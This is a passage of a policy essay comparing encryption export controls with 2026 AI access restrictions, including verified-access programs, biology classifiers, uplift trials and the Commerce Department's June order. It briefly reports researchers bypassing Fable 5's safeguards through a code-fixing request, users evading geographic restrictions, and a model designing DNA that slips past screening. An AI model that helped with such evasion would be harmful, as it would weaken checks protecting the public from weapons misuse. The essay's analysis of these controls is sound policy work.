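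Monitoring approved accounts is also harder than monitoring ordinary ones, because a request for a working exploit is suspicious in itself on a free account but routine for a penetration tester. The company has to look for changes instead, such as a new location, work at unusual hours, or targets that do not fit the business described in the application. The application is more useful as a baseline for judging later behavior than as a test of honesty.

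### Figures a reviewer should ask for

Anthropic states its targets for decision times and admits that Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand, but does not say on its help page how much longer. OpenAI described its growth only as thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also admitted that a technical error in its identity checks led it to remove some individual members' access and ask them to reapply. It apologized but did not say in its notice how many people lost access or for how long.

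A reviewer of such a program would want the number of applications, approvals and refusals for each tier, broken down by country and type of applicant. The reviewer would also want the median decision time and the time that the slowest tenth of applicants waited, since a long wait can lose a firm a contract even if the median is short. The program should also report how often approved users are blocked when doing work that their tier permits. If that rate is close to the rate for ordinary users, the program is collecting identity documents from approved users but giving them little extra access.

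Wrongful refusals are harder to count because the company rarely learns that it has turned away an honest person. One simple way to estimate them is to track people who apply again. If 30 of 100 refused applicants succeed on a second attempt with the same qualifications and a clearer document, at least 30 of the original refusals were probably mistakes. The true number may be higher because some honest applicants never reapply.

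The company should report how many approved accounts it closed for misuse, how long each had been active, and whether the holder had lied to get approved, lent the account or had it stolen. The cause matters because better document checks would stop liars but would not help a researcher whose laptop had been infected. A low count could mean that few impostors got in or that the company failed to recognize them. To find out which, the company can hire testers to obtain approved accounts under false pretenses, or to misuse real ones with the owners' consent, and measure how many it catches and how quickly.

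## Adjusting the policy for chemistry and biology

In chemistry and biology, an attacker may need only a few good answers, and one successful attack could kill many people. We can learn little about such stakes from cryptography, because nobody expected one exported copy of PGP to cause a disaster. But governments have restricted dual-use chemistry and biology for decades, and researchers have begun to measure how much AI models help people in the laboratory.

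### How the three fields differ

| | Computer security | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | Hospitals, power or payments stop working; most deaths are indirect | Mass deaths in one area | A contagious agent spreads worldwide and kills millions |
| Speed of defense | Days to write a fix, often months to install it | Treatment must start almost at once | Months or years to develop a vaccine |
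| Materials and hands-on skill | Little beyond a computer | Controlled chemicals, equipment, practice | Biological material, a laboratory, practice |
| Legitimate users | Millions of programmers and administrators | Students, farmers, a very large industry | Nearly everyone, because patients ask about biology |

A software company can often write a fix within days of learning about a flaw and send it to every customer. Pfizer and BioNTech needed almost eleven months to get from the virus's published genetic sequence to the first major approval of their Covid-19 vaccine, which was extraordinarily fast. A few months' lead over open-weight models is therefore worth less in biology than in software, where programmers can use the time to repair flaws. Vaccine developers also can't prepare for a pathogen that nobody has identified.

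An encryption program could be used as soon as it was exported, but someone with a written plan for a weapon still has to make it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own facilities. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it had hoped, and its attempts with biological agents caused no known deaths. Because making a weapon takes materials and practice, governments have a chance to intervene that they never had with PGP. For the same reason, an AI model is most dangerous where it can replace practice.

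Biology has the most legitimate users, because everyone eventually wants to understand a symptom or a test result. Very few of them need the parts of virology that worry governments. Blocking only those parts would therefore hinder far fewer legitimate users than a broad block, provided a classifier can distinguish the two kinds of question.

### Purposes and lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, but a factory can still use a chemical that armies once used to kill.

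The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what international inspectors check. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with hardly any peaceful use. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics. The rules get lighter as peaceful use becomes more common, but the munitions list had no such allowance for encryption.

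The Australia Group is an informal arrangement among about forty governments, founded in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with foreign supplies. Its members agree on lists of ingredients, pathogens, toxins and equipment, and each country licenses exports under its own law. The lists also cover related technology, but exempt public information and basic scientific research.

According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, American law has for more than 30 years required exporters to get a license to send any item abroad, even one not on the lists, if they know it will help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Exporters count as knowing if they are aware of a high probability that it will, or if they deliberately avoid finding out. Exporters who notice warning signs must resolve them before shipping. A related rule bars Americans from helping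 with such weapons even if they use only published information. CSET argues that this raises no free speech problem because the rule restricts conduct rather than information.

Rules based on purpose suit chemistry and biology, since the same chemical can be a medicine or a poison. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. But an AI company often can't tell what a user intends. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and study traits including how easily it spreads. Researchers Anthropic investigated had evaded its geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic closed their accounts even though it could not determine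 whether they meant harm.

Anthropic treated concealment as a warning sign, as an exporter would, which seems reasonable when the subject is this dangerous. But disguising an experiment's purpose should count for more than hiding a location. A scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable has an obvious innocent reason to hide where she is, but much less reason to disguise what the experiment is for.

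### The Fouchier manuscript

The closest biological counterpart to the cryptography cases began with Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. He and his colleagues altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. They described the work in general terms in September 2011 and wanted to publish it in the American journal *Science*. A US government advisory board first opposed publishing the full details, then reversed itself in March 2012 by 12 votes to 6.

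The Dutch government separately told Fouchier he needed an export license. European rules controlled the technology in his manuscript but exempted basic scientific research. Fouchier said his study was basic research that also had practical benefits for surveillance and for developing vaccines and drugs, according to *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. A Dutch official answered that the exemption did not apply. European law defines basic research as work without a mainly practical aim, so each benefit Fouchier cited in favor of publishing weakened his claim to the exemption.

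Fouchier said, "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," but he soon applied. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) puts the possible penalty for publishing without a license at six years in prison and a $102,000 fine. On April 23, 2012, officials discussed his H5N1 research with scientists and security experts in The Hague. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* reports that the responsible minister approved publication within days.

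Erasmus then sued over the principle. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government, ruling that publishing without a license would have broken European law on the spread of biological weapons (Dutch News' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013)). The judges added that officials should read exceptions strictly and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic research, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling. The appeals judges thought the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had already applied for and received a license.

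Bernstein's lawsuit over his encryption program ended much the same way, because the government changed its rules before the full court could rehear it. Neither case produced a binding answer on whether a government may license publication. Both disputes also depended on the distinction between basic research and knowledge that people can apply directly, which George Davida had called unworkable in 1981.

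The Dutch government had a stronger argument than American officials had against Bernstein, because strong encryption mostly protects the people who install it. An airborne flu virus could cause a pandemic if it escaped from the lab of an honest scientist repeating the experiment. Checking the reader's intentions doesn't prevent accidents, so a refusal policy for biology has to consider what happens when well-meaning people follow the answer.

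The procedure worked fairly well once Fouchier applied. Officials had one manuscript, met people who understood it, and decided quickly. A company could handle unusual research requests in a similar way, but not ordinary questions. An exemption for anything a user calls "basic research" would be useless, because the user would decide what it covers.

### What the novice trial found

How strict the policy should be depends on how much a model adds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks of summer 2025, both groups worked without instruction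 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless virus that biologists use as a research tool. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five people without AI (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference.

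The AI group did better on most of the easier measures. In that group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably.

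The tasks were much harder than the team expected. It had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates it observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is decent evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it cannot show whether those steps would stop most novices whatever model they use or whether a model would help with them.

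Many readers took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only through practice. The participants' views fit that interpretation, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's confidence in the models fell over the weeks.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them at the bench. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But laboratory notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used a wrong method. Only the other 29 could have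 succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did.

That raises the success rate at the bench from about 21% (12 of 56) to 41%. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because the people who chose correctly were probably more careful. Still, much of the failure came from bad choices that a better model could have corrected. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect a new trial to find more uplift.

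Repeating the trial for every model would be slow. According to one trial author's account, published by the AI evaluation organization METR (2026), the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The cost is modest for an AI company, but the results appeared in February 2026, after developers had already released stronger models. A company therefore has to set its policy for a new model before laboratory results are available.

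Even a clear measurement of uplift would not convert directly into risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The forecast is only informed opinion, but it makes sense that risk would rise less than uplift, since an attacker faces obstacles that a trial does not include.

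### Evidence on trained users and on chemistry

Models help much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Most of the models came from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so progress in AI cannot explain the gap between the two studies. More likely causes are the laboratory trial's bench work and the number of steps that all had to go right. Almost 90% of participants in the computer-based study also reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

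Anthropic's evidence on Fable 5 mostly concerns people with training. In June 2026, Anthropic treated the model underlying Fable 5 as able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, though this was much less clear than it had been for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By August, Anthropic described the possible uplift from Fable 5 as significant and as something a malicious actor "could not find anywhere else".

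The strongest evidence for that concern came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice against an imagined engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outscored all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But there were only six teams, and none did the exercise without the model, so the time saved is the graders' guess. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, all five teams produced plans with critical gaps.

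In Anthropic's chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. The model gave significant uplift over the internet, and participants generally rated the uplift as moderate. Its mistakes included faulty arithmetic, wrong notation for molecules, and invented quantities stated as confidently as real ones. The plans were plausible on paper, but the model could not solve the problems of making a chemical work at scale. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the result considerably.

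Most other chemistry evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that every leading model it tested beat the human expert score of 43.3% on a set of questions related to chemical weapons. On another test, some models refused only about a third of dangerous chemistry requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model released this autumn, uses the same kind of knowledge test but says that a high score does not by itself show an ability to make weapons.

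In Beam's human trial on biology, participants did no better with Beam than with a comparable open-weight model. This does not contradict Anthropic's finding, because the two companies used different baselines. Beam might help people much more than a search engine does, but no more than a model they could download for free. A reviewer needs both comparisons, because the gain over an open-weight model shows what a refusal could prevent today, while the gain over the internet alone shows how much the available models have already changed what people can do.

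Together these studies suggest that models give modest help to beginners doing laboratory work and considerably more to trained people making plans. Nobody has published a large laboratory trial with experienced biologists, the group that the evidence gives most reason to worry about. Anthropic also could not test in a laboratory whether its model's designs would work. Its caution therefore rests on expert opinion and paper exercises, which are weak support for a broad restriction but a fair reason for a temporary one.

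### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic's leading models have long had classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic added a much broader biology classifier and launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The company says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who had no interest in biology.

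Patients could not use Fable 5 to interpret a laboratory result or understand a symptom. Students lost its help with coursework, and clinicians lost its help with clinical tasks. Researchers lost the most, because their questions were hard enough for the stronger model to make a difference. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* quotes a joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and reports that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

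In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model handled the blocked questions, which reduced these losses. By August that model was Opus 5, which Anthropic treats as also able to help with known weapons. This fallback withholds the newest research abilities, but the older weapons classifiers still have to catch plainly dangerous requests.

On August 7 Anthropic announced a revised classifier. Anthropic staff had rewritten the rules on allowed and restricted content, describing harmless uses in detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then made new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and tested it. Biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% across Anthropic's products.

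Everyday health questions, education and more clinical work now usually reach Fable 5, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1 in September.

Like the reported 60% drop in security interventions, the 85% figure includes justified blocks as well as mistaken ones. Anthropic said the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but published no matching figure for the harmful requests it misses. Judging by the types of question it unblocked, Anthropic seems to have taken on little extra risk, since explaining a cholesterol test to someone doesn't help an attacker.

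Anthropic could fill this gap by running the old and new classifiers on the same secret set of harmful requests, written by specialists, and publishing how many each one missed. The test set would have to be large, because a classifier that catches all of 300 requests could still have a true miss rate of about 1%. The requests should also include long projects split into innocent-looking questions.

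### False refusals and physical controls

Anthropic defends its broad launch by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In the security example, a strict classifier refused 3,000 legitimate requests for each extra malicious one it caught. That ratio is easier to justify if the malicious request might contribute to a pandemic, because a million deaths would outweigh the frustration of any plausible number of students.

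But blocking research can also lead to deaths. Suppose a restriction delays by one day a medicine that will save 10,000 people a year. About 27 people die because of the delay. Suppose the restriction also makes an attack that would kill a million people less likely. Lowering the chance of the attack by one in 10,000 would save 100 lives on average and justify the delay, but lowering it by one in 100,000 would save only ten. The break-even point is about one in 36,500, and nobody can estimate a classifier's real effect that precisely.

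The argument from catastrophe therefore applies only to questions whose answers would noticeably help someone carry out an attack. It justifies a wide safety margin around questions about making or spreading a dangerous agent, but it justified blocking questions about symptoms only as a stopgap while Anthropic lacked a classifier that could tell the two kinds of question apart.

Critics of broad refusals would put more effort into controlling materials. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. Chemical suppliers can likewise verify customers and report suspicious orders. These checks work whichever model the buyer consulted, including an open-weight one with no safeguards. They also affect almost no one else, since a patient with a question about a virus doesn't order DNA, and a laboratory that does already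 has an address, a budget and usually a safety officer.

For known agents, the physical stage is the better place to be strict, and Aum Shinrikyo's difficulties suggest how much that stage can matter. But physical controls also have weaknesses. DNA screening has been largely voluntary, so a buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen. Control lists cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. In Anthropic's chemistry trial, some of the plans that looked plausible on paper relied on chemicals and supplies that no list controls. Suppliers could catch such purchases only by asking customers what they want the items for.

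Neither approach does much against a state. A government can run its own laboratories, and Anthropic concedes that a highly capable government might have a significant chance of stealing the unrestricted model if it tried hard. Refusals probably matter most for small groups of trained people without state support. They know enough to benefit from a strong model but not enough to do easily without one, and they still have to buy their materials from suppliers.

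Such a group has to get past both the model's safeguards and the suppliers' checks, so a company should be especially careful about requests for help defeating the checks. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA that gets past screening and would still assemble into a dangerous virus. For 2 of 10 pathogens, the June model produced workable designs that got past at least one screening method. A policy can reasonably block such help for the general public, because so few people have a good reason to test DNA screening that a company can verify each of them.

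## Deciding who sets restrictions and how they are reviewed and withdrawn

A restriction that made sense at first can become useless or harmful, as the 40-bit limit did. Someone with the authority to change it then has to notice. Under the encryption rules, officials with that authority had little reason to use it, and the people a restriction hurt had almost no way to make them.

### How officials decided on licenses

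The Export Control Act of 1949 largely exempted export rules from public comment and court review, according to the National Research Council. The State Department nearly always followed the NSA's advice on encryption licenses. The NSA knew the products well, but it stood to lose intelligence whenever strong encryption went abroad.

Exporters of ordinary dual-use goods had more protection, because the Commerce Department licensed those goods under a different law. In 1996 the National Research Council's committee on cryptography policy compared the two systems:

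| | Munitions (State Department) | Dual-use goods (Commerce Department) |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high risk of diversion to a banned country |
| Foreign availability | Officials could ignore it | Officials had to consider it |
| Court review of licensing decisions | No | Yes |
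| Regular review of the control list | No | Yes |

When the State Department refused an encryption license, it did not have to explain why. Sometimes it legally could not, because the reason was classified. The exporter had no independent body to appeal to.

Some of the working rules were also hard to find. The State Department published the technical conditions for quick approval of 40-bit products in a newsletter, so it could change them without inviting public comment. The committee found no analysis supporting the choice of 40 bits and thought the figure was probably a political compromise. One company told the committee it had removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including authentication features the rules allowed.

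Officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications within a few weeks at most. Exporters described a much slower process. Both accounts could be accurate, because officials started counting when a company formally applied. By then, the company had often spent far longer negotiating design changes with the NSA, and companies that expected a refusal never applied. If 100 companies each want to export a product, the NSA warns off 40, and 59 of the other 60 get licenses, the approval rate is 98%, even though only 59% of the companies can export. An AI company's approval figures for verified access can mislead in the same way if many people give up before submitting the form.

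Licensing statistics remained hard to interpret after the rules loosened. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* covers 1,094 encryption license applications in fiscal year 2000. The bureau, then the Commerce Department's licensing office, denied nine of them (less than 1%) and returned another 243 (22%) without acting on them. Some exporters whose applications were returned may not have needed a license and others may have given up, but the total doesn't show how many were in each group.

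National security officials described their relations with the industry as fairly harmonious. Yet several companies would speak to the committee only in confidence, because they feared that criticism would count against their next application. AI companies should expect a similar reluctance to criticize openly from verified professionals who depend on access for their living. Whoever collects those users' complaints should have no role in approving their accounts.

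### The 1996 recommendations

Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances. They concluded that the public could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified information, which mattered in particular operations but was not essential to the overall argument. The National Research Council published these recommendations, among others:

- Americans should stay free to make, sell and use whatever encryption they like at home.
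- Congress and the executive branch should make policy through open public discussion and under the rule of law.
- Companies should be able to export 56-bit DES products easily, and the government should raise that limit periodically.
- Approved foreign companies should get stronger products quickly if they agreed to provide decrypted information in response to lawful requests.
- The government should make its licensing rules, deadlines and criteria clearer.

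The committee wanted to relax the controls in steps and keep some of them. Officials could then see how much each step reduced intelligence gathering before taking the next, and the remaining controls would "buy time" for the agencies to adapt.

The National Research Council's advice about procedure has aged better than its choice of key length. Its committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine broke a DES key two years later. Periodic increases that only kept pace with hardware would not have helped much, because exported encryption would have stayed as easy to break as before. The council assumed that computing speed doubled every 18 months. If the government had added one bit to the 40-bit limit at each doubling from 1992, exporters would have had 45 bits by 2000, when customers were asking for 128. Reviewers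 therefore also need to consider whether a limit is still worth having, not just where to set it.

### Why the government gave way

The report had no immediate effect on policy. When President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department late in 1996, his order withheld some of the most valuable protections that applied to other dual-use goods. He declared that encryption exports could do harm even if comparable products were available abroad, and that courts could not review questions about foreign availability without exposing classified information. The Commerce Secretary could consider foreign products but did not have to.

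On September 16, 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced the main relaxation of encryption export controls, and the new rules followed in January 2000. Diffie and Landau suggest several causes for the change, and the timing helps distinguish between them.

Pressure from Congress fits the timing best. From 1996, members introduced bills to limit the President's discretion over encryption exports, later under the name SAFE (Security and Freedom through Encryption). At first the sponsors were far short of the votes to override a veto. In 1999 a SAFE bill passed all five House committees with jurisdiction, and it was headed for a floor vote when Gore made his announcement. By changing the rules itself, the administration kept the power to change them again. Gore was also running for president and wanted the support of Silicon Valley, which opposed the controls.

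Litigation probably mattered more for source code than for ordinary products. When Gore spoke, the government had lost before the appeals panel in Bernstein's case and risked a worse defeat in the Supreme Court. But the panel's opinion did not cover compiled programs, so the case can't explain why the government also allowed exports of finished retail software.

Foreign competition best explains the second round of changes, in October 2000. European governments had largely cooperated with Washington until details emerged about Echelon, an American-led surveillance network that intercepted commercial satellite traffic. Many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies. In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of encryption export controls among its members and their close partners. The Clinton administration announced similar changes on July 17, which the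 Bureau of Export Administration said were meant to coordinate American policy with the European rules.

These pressures grew out of rising demand. Internet commerce needed encryption, and programmers around the world could add it to open-source software that no single exporter controlled. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying more commercial software. Export rules that kept that software weak would force the military to keep paying for custom products, so the controls now had a cost inside the government too.

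The intelligence agencies rarely discussed in public how far they had adapted, so this is harder to judge. They seem to have kept much of what they valued under the January rules. Equipment for large communications networks did not qualify for the looser rules for retail products, many sales to foreign governments still needed a license, and manufacturers had to submit products for a technical review that showed officials how the products worked. Diffie and Landau called this a clever compromise between business and intelligence.

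Demand had been rising for years before the government decided to relax the controls, but the committee votes and the court defeat came within months of that decision. Growing demand probably made the change inevitable, and Congress and the courts determined when it came. The controls' own procedures contributed very little, because officials did not have to review the munitions list on a schedule and exporters could not go to court to force a review.

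The government lifted many of the restrictions but kept its authority to impose them. Exporters of strong encryption still rely on License Exception ENC and need a license for embargoed countries and some sales to foreign governments. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same body of regulations to restrict an AI model.

### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 2, 2026, the White House issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing powerful models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to fix flawed code.

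In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) sets out two differing accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic added in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

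At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans, to whom the rule did not apply.

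The Commerce Department lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 it exempted a group of trusted American organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the organizations included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

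By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. In 1996 the National Research Council's committee had found that, besides causing delay, encryption licensing was meant to let officials monitor and influence commercial products. The June order had much the same effect. Anthropic changed its product during private talks with officials, and the programmers who would face more false positives had no part in those talks.

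When Anthropic reproduced the exploit demonstration on other models, it also found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws described in the Amazon report. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if the results are right, the order took a useful tool away from defenders without denying attackers the ability that had alarmed officials.

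Officials may also have feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it, according to a single-source report mentioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. Hoefer's main point is that the government never said whether it would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, or only a model that adds to what adversaries can already do with other tools.

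A rule restricting any dangerous ability would apply to nearly every leading model. The case for such a rule is still serious, because nobody can recall an ability after it has spread. The rule would also be easier to apply, since officials wouldn't have to keep measuring what rival models can do. Hoefer notes that a government center already tests frontier models before release, so officials have a starting point, but they have not published which findings lead to which restrictions.

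Eighteen days was fast compared with encryption licensing, but Anthropic is a very large company whose dispute reached the Commerce Secretary. A small developer without lawyers or contacts in Washington might have waited much longer, as small encryption firms did. The shutdown also gave foreign customers a reason to choose models that the US government can't shut off. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict American controls encourage buyers to switch to alternatives, even inferior ones, and other countries to develop them.

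### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that a certain transaction now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has regularly used such letters to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never used one this broadly.

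Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The department's own regulations also let it require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, though that is an odd basis for denying access to a Canadian.

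The central legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Inside the United States, the deemed export rule applies only if the company "releases" controlled technology or source code. An engineer who hands a foreign colleague secret source code has clearly released it. A Claude user gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, code or design. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the Commerce Department would have to stretch the word "release" considerably to cover that exchange.

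The department's past positions support this objection. In a 2016 rule it explained that potential access to technology is not a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it treated remote use of software as not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would bring remote access under export control. Its supporters evidently thought the department lacked, or might lack, that power, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

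The government could reply that access lets foreigners copy the model through distillation, which Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answer a release. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because distillation may capture more of a model's value than reverse engineering usually captures of a program's.

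The government could also argue that some of the model's answers are themselves technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that this could include an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool. Because the user clearly receives that answer, the government would not have to show that Anthropic had released the model. However, this argument covers only dangerous answers, while the order also stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as proofreading a letter. To justify a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

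The legal case for the order was strongest for Anthropic employees who worked directly with the weights, because giving a foreign person the weights is probably a release. Some of those employees may also have been best able to repair the safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, before the court had ruled. That left little for a judge to cancel, much as new rules had done in Bernstein's case.

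Such a suit is difficult even while the order is still in force. The 2018 statute exempts most export control decisions from the general law under which courts review federal agencies. A challenger can argue that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, but usually not that they weighed the evidence badly.

A court reviewed a different government action against Anthropic much more fully. In February and March 2026, the administration labeled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Officials had to give the court their record of the reasons. The judge called that record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michigan Public reported the outcome under the headline *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*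 (2026). No court has examined the evidence behind the June order in this way.

### Notice, reasons and appeals

People usually lose access to an AI model because of a company's decision, not a government order. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a verified professional's access at its sole discretion, and someone it rejects can apply again after seven days. This discretion lets the company act quickly against impostors and correct its own mistakes without outside permission. Reapplying is useful, but it is not an appeal, because the same company applies the same criteria and applicants often don't know why they were rejected.

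Advance notice of a restriction would let users plan. A testing firm that learns a month ahead that its access will shrink can finish a client's job or arrange another tool. An AI company can't wait a month if attackers are already using a jailbreak, but it can tell users immediately what has changed and when it will decide whether to keep the change.

Companies worry that explaining a refusal will help attackers get around the safeguard. They can reduce that risk by naming the rule without describing how they detected the breach. If a bug hunter learns that her request counted as exploit development, which her tier does not cover, she knows which permission she needs. An attacker who gets the same explanation learns little beyond what is already in the published policy. Export officials sometimes would not even tell a company whether a slightly different product would be approved. The National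 Research Council's committee did see a drawback in clear rules, because people go right up to the limit and design around it. This is a good reason for an AI company to keep its classifier's thresholds secret, but not the rule itself.

A real appeal needs a reviewer who did not make the original decision and can reverse it. A company can't offer that for every blocked prompt, but it could for closed accounts, rejected applications and long research projects. For ordinary prompts, it can have specialists review a random sample of blocks. A sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share that were legitimate to within about five percentage points. The specialists would read private conversations, so the company should remove identifying details first and tell users that it does this.

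The company should then publish the results by subject, next to the share of harmful test requests that got through. It needs to publish both, since it could get a perfect score on either measure alone by blocking everything or blocking nothing. An outside evaluator should choose the samples, because the company has an interest in a good result.

A restriction with an expiry date would lapse unless somebody showed that it was still needed, whereas the munitions list stayed the same unless somebody persuaded officials to change it. But an expiry date can fail to force a review. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind the Commerce Department's controls, lapsed in 1994. The President kept the controls in force by executive order and renewed them by notice each August, and nobody had to reconsider the limit on any particular product.

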